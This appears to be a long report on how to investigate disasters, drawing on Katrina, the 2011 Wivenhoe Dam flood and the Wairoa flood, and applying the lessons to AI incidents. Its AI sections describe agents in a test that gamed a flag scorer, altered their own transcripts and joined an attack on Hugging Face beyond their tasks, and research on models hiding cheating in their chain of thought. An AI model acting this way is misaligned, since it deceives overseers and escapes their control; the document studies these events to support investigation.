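Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,000 people in August 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans after the levees failed. House and Senate committees investigated, and the Senate committee reviewed more than 800,000 pages and interviewed more than 300 people. The White House gave the committees thousands of pages and some briefings, but refused to hand over emails and other internal communications of the president's senior advisers or to let those advisers testify. President George W. Bush argued that his advisers would stop giving him frank advice if they expected to have to disclose it.

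The House committee could have tested that argument with a subpoena. Charlie Melancon, a Democrat from Louisiana, proposed one, but the Republican majority voted it down. The committee did subpoena the Pentagon.

The refusal mattered most for investigating the first night. On the evening of 29 August, Marty Bahamonde of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) flew over New Orleans and saw a broken levee and a flooded city. A report based on his account reached the White House shortly after midnight. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, later testified that he told a senior White House official that evening how bad things were. Yet the next day much of the federal government still acted as if the city had escaped the worst.

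Investigators could prove that the report arrived, because other agencies had kept copies, but they could not establish how the advisers interpreted it, what they told the president, or whether a clearer message would have brought help sooner. The House report, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), criticised the White House for failing to sort out conflicting accounts of the damage, but the committee maintained that it had enough information to reach sound findings. It probably had enough to describe what the government did, though explaining why is harder without the papers of the president's advisers.

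### Preserving AI evidence

About three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, 15 Republican state attorneys general warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve the relevant records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). A letter like this is weaker than a court order, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving one will struggle to claim it was an accident, and American courts can penalise a party that loses records it had a duty to keep. The letter couldn't recover anything that OpenAI's systems had already deleted. Alabama's subpoena came three weeks after the letter.

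A duty that exists before the incident avoids this delay. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report incidents, preserve forensic records and be able to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. The last two duties can conflict, since switching off a computer usually wipes any data held only in its working memory. Regulators would need to specify what a developer must save continuously, so that shutting a model down to stop an attack doesn't destroy the evidence.

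The European Union's AI Act deals with another danger, that a developer will repair the system before anyone else can examine it. The provider of a high-risk AI system must investigate a serious incident, but it has to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Air accident investigators have long had similar rules about wreckage.

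The rule requires the provider only to inform the authorities, who may not react in time. It also applies only to "high-risk" systems, which are those used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The rule therefore probably would not have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

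Evidence should in principle be easier to preserve after an AI incident than after a flood. Engineers have to clear a blocked bridge quickly, even if investigators want to examine it, whereas a developer can save an exact copy of a model, its instructions and its test environment, then repair the version in use. But investigators must still be able to run the copy, and OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from research use by the time METR wanted to run it.

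AI evidence also has a weakness that flood evidence lacks, because the agents under investigation can alter it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had altered some of their own transcripts. The Ahr flood destroyed the river gauge at Altenahr but left its earlier readings unchanged.

Developers therefore need to send logs, as the agents produce them, to a separate system where the agents can neither edit nor delete them. That system should also have separate permissions, because an agent that gains administrator access in one place may try to use it elsewhere. Ships carry a comparable system, the voyage data recorder. After El Faro sank, searchers recovered its recorder from about 4,600 metres down, with some 26 hours of data that the crew could not have edited, including conversations on the bridge.

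Ideally the developer's staff could not rewrite the logs either. American securities brokers must already store electronic records in a form nobody can overwrite, or keep a full trail of every change. An AI developer could do the same and give an outsider a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, so that the outsider could later detect any tampering without having read them. The victim of a break-in may also hold useful server logs, much as Catalá held Mazón's messages. But those logs would cover only what the agents did on the victim's machines, and much of an agent's reasoning exists only in the developer's records.

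### Witnesses inside the company

Investigators still need people to explain the logs, and those best able to do so usually work for the developer. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not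 about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and a researcher could break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. But the effect on other potential witnesses is much the same either way. An employee who receives a question from METR now has to wonder whether a full answer might get them fired, and may well give a shorter one.

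The law gives limited help to employees who share information with investigators. California protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or particular people inside the company, but that list doesn't include nonprofit evaluators. A developer could fill part of the gap by agreeing in writing with its investigators on what employees may share and promising not to punish them for sharing it. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows employees to share confidential information, which is a good start.

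Legal compulsion can protect witnesses too. Suárez had been a civil servant since 1993 and was legally required to tell the truth, so nobody could reasonably accuse him of disloyalty for answering. An engineer who talks to METR voluntarily lacks that protection, while one who is subpoenaed can at least tell their employer that they had to answer.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Privacy rules can cause evidence to be erased even when they work as legislators intended, as happened with the palace footage. With AI, the amounts of personal data are far larger. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing the company over copyright, wanted the conversations as evidence. OpenAI objected that the order broke its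 privacy commitments to users who had nothing to do with the case. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September, and the court later ordered it to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

OpenAI had a point, because keeping every conversation indefinitely would expose millions of people to the risk of leaks when almost none of them had any part in an incident. Sampling reduces that risk, but a sample can easily miss the handful of dangerous runs that an investigation of rare events needs to find. A better method is for investigators to write the searches, for the developer's computers to run them over all the records, and for people to read only the matches. Someone independent would need to check that the searches covered every record.

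Privacy is a weaker objection to giving investigators the transcripts when agents break out of an internal test, because those transcripts should contain few customer conversations. They may contain passwords or files taken from the victim, which is a good reason to redact parts of a published report but not to withhold the transcripts from investigators.

The same distinction helps with trade secrets. Developers are right to worry about publication, because a competitor could learn from a model's chain of thought or from details of its training. An investigator who reads the material under a strict duty of confidentiality poses a much smaller risk. The US National Transportation Safety Board listened to the recordings from El Faro's bridge and published a long transcript, but federal law kept the audio private. OpenAI's arrangement with METR was similar in form, since the private report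 quoted more of the agents' reasoning than the public one.

The main difference is who decides what stays secret. When a party to an American lawsuit claims that a document is privileged, a judge can read it in private and reject the claim. No judge examined the White House's reasons for withholding its Katrina papers, because Congress never took the dispute to court. METR likewise had nobody to appeal to when OpenAI cut material from its report.

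## Reconstructing what was decided, and on what information

Once investigators have the records, they must work out who decided what, and why. They should first build a single timeline, preferably using timestamps from clocks that none of the participants controlled, much as the judge in Valencia used call logs and news agency reports. For each important decision, they should then write down what the decision-makers knew at that point, what else they could have done and which rule applied. Finally, they should compare the records people made at the time with the accounts they gave afterwards.

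A detailed later account, sworn to by several professionals, can lead investigators to skip the comparison. An Australian inquiry into the January 2011 flood and Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, skipped it at first and had to reopen its hearings. Over the next ten years, a commission, an anti-corruption body, two courts and several groups of engineers examined largely the same events and reached different conclusions.

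### The dam and its manual

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water for Brisbane and also holds back floods. When the lake is at its normal full level, 67 metres above sea level, more than half of the dam's total capacity is left empty for floodwater. Releasing water early in a flood makes room for more rain but floods rural bridges. Waiting keeps the bridges open, but the engineers may then have to release a lot at once, because the dam is a rockfill embankment and could fail if water flowed over the top. They also have to allow for Lockyer Creek and the Bremer River, which join the Brisbane River below the dam.

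Four engineers ran the dam in shifts. Robert Ayre, the senior engineer, worked for the state-owned company SunWater, and John Ruffini for the State of Queensland. Terry Malone and John Tibaldi worked for Seqwater, the public authority that owned the dam. Their manual, which Tibaldi had drafted, contained four numbered strategies, and they had to choose among these based on how high they predicted the lake would rise. The retired judge John Jerrard describes the strategies in detail in *Advice of John Jerrard QC concerning examination of material* (2012). Flows are in cubic metres per second (m³/s), and Lowood and Moggill are places downstream.

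| Strategy | Predicted lake level | Main aim | Limit on flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Up to 68.5 m | Keep rural bridges open | 1,900 m³/s |
| W2 | 68.5–74 m | Move from protecting bridges to protecting urban areas | 3,500 at Lowood and 4,000 at Moggill, or the river's natural peak if that is lower |
| W3 | 68.5–74 m | Protect urban areas | 4,000 at Moggill, where possible |
| W4 | Above 74 m | Save the dam | None |

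The manual contradicted itself about W2. Under the flowchart on page 23, the engineers were to use W2 whenever they expected flows below 3,500 m³/s at Lowood and 4,000 m³/s at Moggill. The definition on page 27 added the condition about the natural peak, meaning the highest flow the river would reach without any water from the dam. On 8 January that peak was about 530 m³/s at Lowood, and the dam was already releasing more than 900 m³/s. W2 therefore applied under the flowchart, but under the definition the engineers could have used it only by cutting releases to 153 m³/s or less while floodwater was filling the lake, which would have been absurd. Several people had commented on drafts of the manual without spotting the conflict.

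### The decision on Sunday afternoon

The lake had passed 68.5 metres by 8:00 on Saturday 8 January, so W1 no longer applied under either page of the manual. The engineers still kept releases low enough to leave the bridges at Fernvale and Mt Crosby Weir open. At 15:30 on Sunday they conferred, with Tibaldi on the phone, and one of them wrote a note of the discussion in the event log. The New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) reproduces the note, along with emails and records of phone calls from the same day. With these records, an investigator can carry out the second step without relying on anyone's memory.

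The engineers knew that they were holding back about 300,000 megalitres of floodwater (a megalitre is a million litres) and that rain that had already fallen would bring another 500,000. Forecasters expected the rain to move south over the next 24 to 36 hours, towards the creek and river that the dam could not control. That morning Malone had emailed a warning that the rain forecast for the next three days could produce 500,000 to a million megalitres of runoff. The engineers could have raised releases to around 2,000 m³/s, which would have closed both bridges without flooding the city. The manual ranked protecting urban areas above keeping bridges open. The engineers decided to keep releases at about 1,400 m³/s, expecting the lake to remain below 72.5 metres, and Malone then told two councils that the aim was to keep the bridges open.

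They changed their minds within hours. By 19:00 they were planning larger releases, and at 21:00 Malone reported that the objective was now to minimise urban flooding. On Tuesday far more rain fell than forecast, some of it directly on the lake, where there were no rain gauges. The engineers switched to W4 at 8:00. The lake peaked that evening at 74.97 metres, 73 centimetres below the level at which part of an emergency spillway was designed to wash away. By then the dam was releasing 7,500 m³/s, and large areas of Brisbane and the neighbouring city of Ipswich flooded.

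### Six versions of one weekend

In the seven weeks after the flood, the engineers produced at least six accounts of which strategy they had been using, and these differ on when strategies W2 and W3 began. The levels and gate settings were not seriously in dispute.

| Document | Date in 2011 | W2 began | W3 began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malone's summary of the manual | 15 January | 8 January, 8:00 (he typed "6 January") | 8 January, about 18:00 |
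| Spreadsheet of strategies | 15 January | 9 January, about 15:30 | 9 January, by 21:04 |
| Briefing for a minister | 16 January | 9 January, by 19:00 | 10 January, by 6:30 |
| First draft of Seqwater's report | 24 January | Between 15:00 on 7 January and 14:00 on 8 January | Between 19:00 on 9 January and 1:00 on 10 January |
| Ayre's annotated gate records | 19 February | 8 January, 5:00 | 9 January, 21:00 |
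| Seqwater's final report | 2 March | Never | 8 January, 8:00 |

In the final version, the engineers gave priority to the city a day and a half earlier than in most of the others, which made it the most flattering. Tibaldi wrote most of it. He later explained that he had first assumed that W2 had been used, because the flowchart called for it, but then noticed that the releases had been too large for the definition of W2 on page 27. He concluded that the dam must have gone straight from W1 to W3. His draft of 31 January was the first to leave W2 out.

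Tibaldi's method was a reasonable way to work out which strategy best fitted the releases, but it could not show which strategy anyone had chosen. The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry eventually called the reasoning "inherently flawed" because Tibaldi had assumed that the engineers followed the manual, then worked backwards to find the changes of strategy that would make this true.

The commission took a long time to see the problem. The engineers swore that the report was accurate, and the commission copied their chronology into its interim report of 1 August 2011. Seqwater also submitted reviews by four outside experts, who all concluded that the engineers had followed the manual, apart from possible minor deviations. None of them questioned Seqwater's account of events, and at least two had worked from it.

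### The hearings reopen

On 23 January 2012 The Australian, a national newspaper, reported that the engineers' own documents did not support a move to W3 on the Saturday morning. The commission heard 27 witnesses over ten more days of hearings in February. Water Power Magazine's *Queensland floods* quotes the commission's head, the judge Catherine Holmes, defending the earlier failure by saying that the commission had no time to check all the sworn evidence against a "mountain of documents".

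She had a point about the volume of documents, but one of the most awkward had been easy to find. At 17:53 on the Saturday, almost ten hours after the supposed switch to W3, Ayre wrote in a situation report that the size of the flood "will require" W2. Seqwater left this report out of the appendix that was meant to contain all the situation reports. But Ayre had quoted it in full in a statement to the commission in March 2011, and a lawyer asked him about it that April. He said that the reference to W2 was an error. In February 2012 he said instead that he had been thinking about what might happen if the lake fell and then rose again. The commission concluded that he had invented this second explanation.

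The note of Sunday's conference was even harder to reconcile with Seqwater's report. The note placed the dam at "the top end of W1 and the bottom end of W2". The commission read these words literally and found that nothing written during the flood supported a switch to W3 on Saturday.

The commission was careful about what the other evidence could prove. W1 and W3 both permitted releases of up to 1,900 m³/s, so the commission described the release rates as "intractably neutral" on which strategy the engineers had in mind. It also weighed each piece of second-hand evidence separately. On Monday morning a colleague had emailed a Seqwater manager to ask which strategy was in use, and he had answered "W2". The manager could not remember where he had learned this, and the commission declined to assume that an engineer had told him. Two days later the state's director of dam safety wrote that the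 dam "would have been in W2". In that case the commission thought it more likely than not that he had learned this from one of the engineers.

The final report, published on 16 March 2012, found that the engineers had breached the manual from 8:00 on Saturday until Sunday evening, because they had not consciously chosen the right strategy. It also found that Tibaldi and Ayre knew Seqwater's report was misleading and that Malone had reason to suspect it. The commission had no mandate to decide whether this was a crime, so it recommended that the state's Crime and Misconduct Commission investigate the three men.

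Some of its other recommendations would improve almost any reconstruction. Seqwater should record engineers' recollections immediately after a flood, perhaps using an outside interviewer, and should write down its method before it starts the report. Someone who did not write the report should coordinate any peer review. The commission had already recommended adding a line to situation reports for the current strategy, which would have settled most of the argument.

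### Honest confusion or a false account?

The Crime and Misconduct Commission asked Jerrard to examine the material. He agreed that the engineers' account was a reconstruction, and thought that they had run the dam that weekend with little regard for strategy numbers but due regard for the manual's objectives. But he saw no evidence of a crime. An engineer could honestly believe that the dam was in W2 after following the flowchart, then honestly conclude that it had not been after reading the definition. The Commission accepted his advice and closed the matter in August 2012, according to its *CMC finalises examination Wivenhoe Dam engineers conduct*. The examination covered only how the engineers described their decisions afterwards, not how they had operated the gates.

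Jerrard was probably right that there was no case for prosecution, since perjury requires a witness to know that their evidence is false, and the manual could believably have confused the engineers. But the manual contradicted itself only on the choice between W2 and W3. Both pages ruled out W1 once the lake passed 68.5 metres, so Jerrard's explanation cannot account for why the engineers still placed themselves partly in W1 on Sunday afternoon. Jerrard also summarised the weekend's records as showing that the engineers had said they were in W2, while the commission read them as showing a dam still in W1 and about to enter W2. Ayre's "will require" fits the commission's reading better.

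### The class action

In 2014 Rodriguez & Sons, which owned a flooded sports shop in Brisbane, sued Seqwater, SunWater and the State on behalf of thousands of flood victims. The trial began in December 2017, and the judge ruled on 29 November 2019. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019), he found all four engineers negligent because they had failed to use rainfall forecasts as the manual required and had put keeping bridges open ahead of protecting the city from flooding. He called these "systemic failures" to apply a manual that the engineers had drafted themselves, and did not accept that they were mistakes made in the heat of the moment. He later assigned 50 per cent of the liability to Seqwater, 30 per cent to SunWater and 20 per cent to the State.

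SunWater and the State settled for A$440 million, according to *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, a peer-reviewed case study. Seqwater won its appeal on 8 September 2021. Flood victims then applied to take the case to the High Court of Australia, and their application was still pending in March 2022.

Much of the appeal depended on whether engineers should count releases of water when predicting the lake's level. Suppose that forecast rain would raise the lake to 75 metres with the gates shut but only to 72 with the gates open. An engineer who ignores releases predicts 75 and must use W4, while one who counts them predicts 72 and stays in W2 or W3. The trial judge had decided that the manual required engineers to assume no releases, and most of his findings of negligence depended on this. The New South Wales Court of Appeal disagreed, though it agreed with him that the engineers had to take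 forecasts into account.

The appeal judges also applied a more lenient test. Queensland law protects a public authority unless its conduct was "so unreasonable that no public or other authority" with its functions could properly consider it reasonable. No witness had testified about what other dam operators would have thought. Seqwater was answerable only for its own employees, Malone and Tibaldi, who had followed a plan set by SunWater's Ayre.

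At the trial, Malone agreed that by 11:00 on Sunday, raising releases was the only reasonable decision. The appeal judges accepted this as a fair admission about what he knew at the time, and wrote that the engineers should have moved to W3 before the afternoon conference. Seqwater still won, because waiting a few hours for that conference was not unreasonable enough to make it liable.

### Where the experts disagreed

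Some of the disagreement was about what it means to use a strategy. For the commission, an engineer used W3 only if he knowingly chose it. The outside reviewers mostly asked whether the releases fell within W3's limits, which they did. The appeal judges said that, for the question before them, it did not matter which strategy the engineers believed they were following. So the reviewers could find that the engineers had complied with the manual, and the commission could find a breach, even if they agreed on all the gate positions.

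They also read the manual differently. Brian Shannon, one of Seqwater's reviewers, relied on page 27 and thought W2 was obviously unworkable. Another, Leonard McDonald, followed the flowchart and could not see why the engineers had skipped W2. The two courts similarly disagreed about whether to count releases.

Whether the engineers operated the dam well was a separate question. Water Power Magazine reported that Mark Babister, the commission's own hydrologist, thought they had come very close to the best possible result within the manual's constraints. Two US federal agencies reviewed Seqwater's report for the Queensland government and called the decisions "prudent", according to Insurance News (2012). Neither opinion contradicts the finding that the engineers' account was unreliable, because people can operate a dam well and still give a poor account of what they did. A reader who sees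 that experts "cleared" somebody should find out what question the experts answered and whether they checked that person's account or assumed it was true.

### A framework for AI agents

Investigators of AI incidents face a similar difficulty, because a log can show that an agent deleted a file without showing what goal or instruction it was acting on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for generating and testing possible explanations. It adapts methods from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's error to the conditions and organisational habits that made the error likely.

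"Incident Analysis for AI Agents" sorts causes into three categories. System factors stay the same wherever someone uses the agent. They include its training data, its training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does. They come immediately before the harm, but system and contextual factors help produce them.

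To test these explanations, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools. In an invented example, a charity asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its donor list. The agent deletes 300 entries that are not duplicates but belong to people who share an address with another donor, usually their spouse. Just before the deletions, the database returns a warning that the first names do not match.

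| Category | Possible cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding cut off long messages, so the model never received the warning | The scaffolding code; the database's message compared with the text the model received |
| System | Training rewarded finishing tasks without asking questions | Training records; repeated trials with the same model |
| Contextual | The charity never defined "duplicate" | The instruction, as recorded in the activity log |
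| Contextual | The agent could delete entries when it needed only to flag them | The tool's permission settings |
| Cognitive | The model received the warning but treated a shared address as proof | The chain of thought and the actions that followed |

Several of these could be true at once, and they need different fixes. If the scaffolding cut off the warning, retraining the model to heed warnings wouldn't help. A single factor can also belong to two categories, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. They see the categories as a way to find remedies, so an investigator shouldn't spend long arguing about labels.

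The Wivenhoe method fits this framework. The database's clock, which the agent did not control, gives the time of each deletion. The activity log shows what information the agent had. The tool settings show its options, which might have included archiving the entries or asking the charity. The system prompt may contain a relevant rule, such as one requiring the agent to confirm before deleting anything.

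The charity could also ask the agent the next day why it acted as it did. The answer would probably be fluent and might be correct, but if the model had only the log to go on, it would be doing what Tibaldi did, finding a reason that fits the record. Investigators should treat such an answer as a hypothesis.

The framework helps investigators list possible causes more than it helps them choose between them, particularly when the cause lies in training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. Even with full access to its own records, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem.

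### How METR and Redwood read the evidence

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also had more documents than three people could read in six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on their main message board. METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable".

Software sorted the messages into categories so that the investigators could chart what the agents were working on hour by hour. It was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the automated scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR merged the two categories, a good example of drawing only the distinctions the evidence supports. The investigators also had to reconstruct the times in their charts, so they may be slightly wrong. A small share of the agents' communications was missing from the data, and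 METR could not explain why many agents stopped early on 12 July.

METR used random samples to answer some questions. One agent had acted as a coordinator, handing out hundreds of assignments. To estimate how far its influence had spread, METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to it. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half, so the finding supports little more than the claim that a substantial minority of agents received such work.

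The investigators also misread "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, as a stage of a project. They learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, usually the coordinator's. An AI system reading thousands of files could have repeated the same mistake in every summary, so agreement among the summaries would not show that they were right. People need to read a random sample of the original files and report how often the AI system was wrong. It would also help to repeat the analysis with a model from another company, since METR's free credits were for OpenAI's own models.

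With those checks, AI could still fix the weakness Holmes described. A commission has no time to compare every sworn statement with every log entry, but software could do it, and a person can quickly verify each contradiction it finds. With such a tool, the Queensland commission might have noticed Ayre's situation report in April 2011, nine months before a newspaper forced it to address the issue.

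### What a chain of thought can show

At Wivenhoe, nobody could work out the engineers' reasoning from the gate settings. Investigators of an AI incident may have the agent's chain of thought, and they will hope it shows why the agent acted as it did.

In the Hugging Face case, the attack would have been hard to understand from the agents' actions alone. To pass each exercise, an agent had to hack a target and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without hacking anything, and they could have submitted them and stopped. But their reasoning and messages show that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they went looking for information about the scorer. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented that check. Investigators could therefore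 reconstruct a false belief that drove the attack, which is the sort of information the second step of the method calls for. The transcripts also show agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joining in anyway.

A chain of thought can nevertheless leave out what influenced a decision. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, it mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only about a quarter of the time. An investigator who read only the reasoning would usually have misunderstood why the model gave its answer. So if the text shows no bad motive, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

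Training can make this worse. Ezell and colleagues cite 2025 research by Baker and colleagues, in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. When the researchers strongly penalised models for reasoning about cheating, the models could learn to hide it. Before relying on a chain of thought, an investigator needs to know whether the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look good. That information is in the training records, which were outside METR's scope at OpenAI.

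There is a reasonable case for giving a model's written reasoning more weight when the task is long and difficult. In 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several companies and institutes argued that models need to write out intermediate steps to solve sufficiently hard problems, much as a person needs paper for long division. A multi-day attack involving hundreds of agents is closer to that kind of problem than a quiz question is. They also warned that this view of a model's reasoning is fragile and that changes in training could remove it.

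The Hugging Face agents also had a reason to disguise their records, since they believed a scorer would read them, and some altered parts of their transcripts. Even unaltered text can be hard to understand. METR marked some passages it was unsure how to interpret, and outside readers cannot check its paraphrases against the original words.

Investigators should treat a chain of thought like the note of the engineers' Sunday conference. It was written at the time, which makes it more valuable than an explanation produced weeks later. The conference note could be trusted partly because it matched the gate settings and Malone's phone calls that afternoon. AI investigators should likewise check whether an agent's reasoning matches its actions, its messages to other agents and the logs on machines it could not alter. Where possible, they should also run the model again with the supposed motive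 removed, for example by telling it truthfully that nobody will check how it obtained the flag. If it still attacks, the chain of thought did not contain the whole reason.

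## Judging past decisions without hindsight

Once investigators have worked out what someone knew and decided, they have to judge whether the decision was reasonable. By then they know that the river flooded or that the agents broke out. That knowledge can lead them to overestimate how predictable the event was (hindsight bias) or to judge the decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time (outcome bias).

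Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a flood at 5 per cent and decides not to warn, and the river then floods and kills people. An investigator with hindsight bias thinks any competent forecaster would have put the chance at 30 or 40 per cent. An investigator with outcome bias may accept the 5 per cent estimate but still call the decision bad because people died.

### Three experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiments on hindsight bias. In one of them, students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the background. Four other groups were each also given a different ending: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the background. On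 average, students who had read no ending gave a British victory a chance of about 34 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57 per cent. Students who believed a false ending similarly rated that ending as more likely.

Fischhoff then asked people who knew the ending to answer as they would have without knowing it, or to guess what other students who didn't know it had said. An inquiry has to do much the same. Participants still overestimated what they or the other students would have foreseen, and they were largely unaware that knowing the ending had influenced them.

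To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, with the probabilities stated so that nobody had to estimate them. In one, a physician decides to go ahead with heart surgery on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life, but it kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, though nothing else in the description had changed. Across all the matched pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey also found that even people who said outcomes should not affect their ratings rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

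The experiment had only twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) describes a repeat with 692 people, who showed the same bias.

Baron and Hershey pointed out that outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. If investigators have no idea what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is some evidence that the decision was bad. The disaster adds no further evidence once they have all the information the decision-maker had, which is a good reason to finish reconstructing that information before judging anybody.

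*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested the effect of hindsight using a hypothetical case about a flood. Seventy-six students at Stanford University heard half-hour recordings, accompanied by slides. The city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when no boats use the river. If ice or debris jammed under the bridge, the operator could raise it and prevent a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one makes sense if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10 per cent.

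Some students took part in a mock planning hearing, set before the bridge's first winter, and decided whether the city should hire an operator. Others were jurors in a mock trial, set after the city had gone without one. A loose barge had lodged under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The six witnesses gave almost identical evidence in both versions, and the judge told the jurors to consider only what the city could have known when it decided. Six of the 25 planners (24 per cent) would have hired the operator, but 15 of the 26 jurors (58 per cent) held the city liable for not hiring one.

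The evidence in the story favoured the planners. The river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the previous 60 years, or about 8 per cent, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. In most of those five years, a flood would also have required something to jam under the bridge. But Kamin and Rachlinski did not assume that people judge accurately before a disaster. People may underestimate dangers they have not yet experienced, so a gap between the two groups does not show which group was right.

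The jurors in this experiment were students who never discussed the case. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999) ran a similar test about a railway accident with adults eligible for jury service. About a third of those who judged the risk without knowing of the accident wanted to stop the trains, while about two thirds of those who knew of it wanted to punish the railway for running them.

### What reduces the bias

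Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly works. In Kamin and Rachlinski's third group, the judge warned jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. The defence lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had come. Fourteen of these 25 jurors (56 per cent) still held the city liable.

Other researchers had already tried urging people to make more effort and rewarding them for unbiased answers, and neither helped. Making people state reasons why something else could have happened helped a little, but asking for too many reasons can increase the bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways the British–Gurkha war could have ended differently. Those asked for ten struggled, apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the real ending had been hard to avoid, and showed more hindsight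 bias. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found about as much of it in the studies that tried to reduce it as in the others.

An inquiry can therefore ask its members to write down two or three plausible alternatives, but it shouldn't expect this to help much. A promise at the front of the report to avoid hindsight helps even less.

Keeping the outcome from the people judging a decision works better. Legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that jurors decide whether a defendant took enough care before they learn what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only way to remove hindsight bias completely, but considered it impractical because jurors would infer from the lawsuit that an accident had happened.

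Inquiries, which have more freedom than courts, could give experienced forecasters or engineers a batch of real cases, each with the record ending at the moment of decision, and ask what they would have done. Most should be cases that ended harmlessly, so that the panel cannot guess which one is under investigation. A famous flood would be hard to disguise, but an AI developer's security alerts would be easier to use because few outsiders have seen them and software can cut a log at an exact second. The panel's answers would show whether competent people found the danger obvious, but not whether the original decision was right, since a whole profession can be complacent.

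Investigators can also judge a decision against a standard that predates it. This is the most practical of the remedies if the standard is specific enough to act on.

### The Wairoa review

On 26 June 2024 the Wairoa River flooded the low-lying part of Wairoa, a remote town on New Zealand's North Island, and damaged more than 400 homes and businesses. A bar of sand and gravel lies across the river's mouth, and the gap in the bar moves along the coast. When the gap narrows or moves too far from the main channel, floodwater backs up towards the town. The Hawke's Bay Regional Council can send diggers to cut a new gap, but the job takes five to seven days and depends on sea, tide and river conditions. The town had no other protection against this kind of flood.

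The council put its contractor on standby on Friday 21 June but did not tell it to go ahead until Monday afternoon, according to Hamilton-Irvine in the Gisborne Herald. The diggers started on Tuesday, and the river flooded the town early on Wednesday.

The government ordered a rapid review led by Mike Bush, who had also examined the Auckland floods. The resulting *Review of the Management of the Wairoa River Bar* (Ministry for the Environment, 2024) called it "surprising" that the council had not tried to open the bar well before the forecast rain, given the position of the gap, the expected heavy seas and the weather warnings. It also accused the council of "optimism bias", a tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence suggests.

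The reviewers could point to several documents written before the June flood. National guidance from 2010 told councils to take a precautionary approach to flooding. In its review of Cyclone Gabrielle, which hit the region in 2023, Bush's team had already recommended planning for worst cases. Local people had raised concerns about the bar with the council in April 2024, and the bar had contributed to flooding in each of the previous three years, so the danger at the river mouth could have been recognised before the flood.

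But an official can't tell from a call for precaution when to send the diggers. After any flood, investigators can find some precaution that nobody took, so with a standard this loose they can fault almost any decision that turned out badly. The manual for Wivenhoe Dam at least specified the lake levels at which engineers were to change strategy, whereas the council's operating instructions for the Wairoa bar had no clear trigger, as the reviewers themselves complained.

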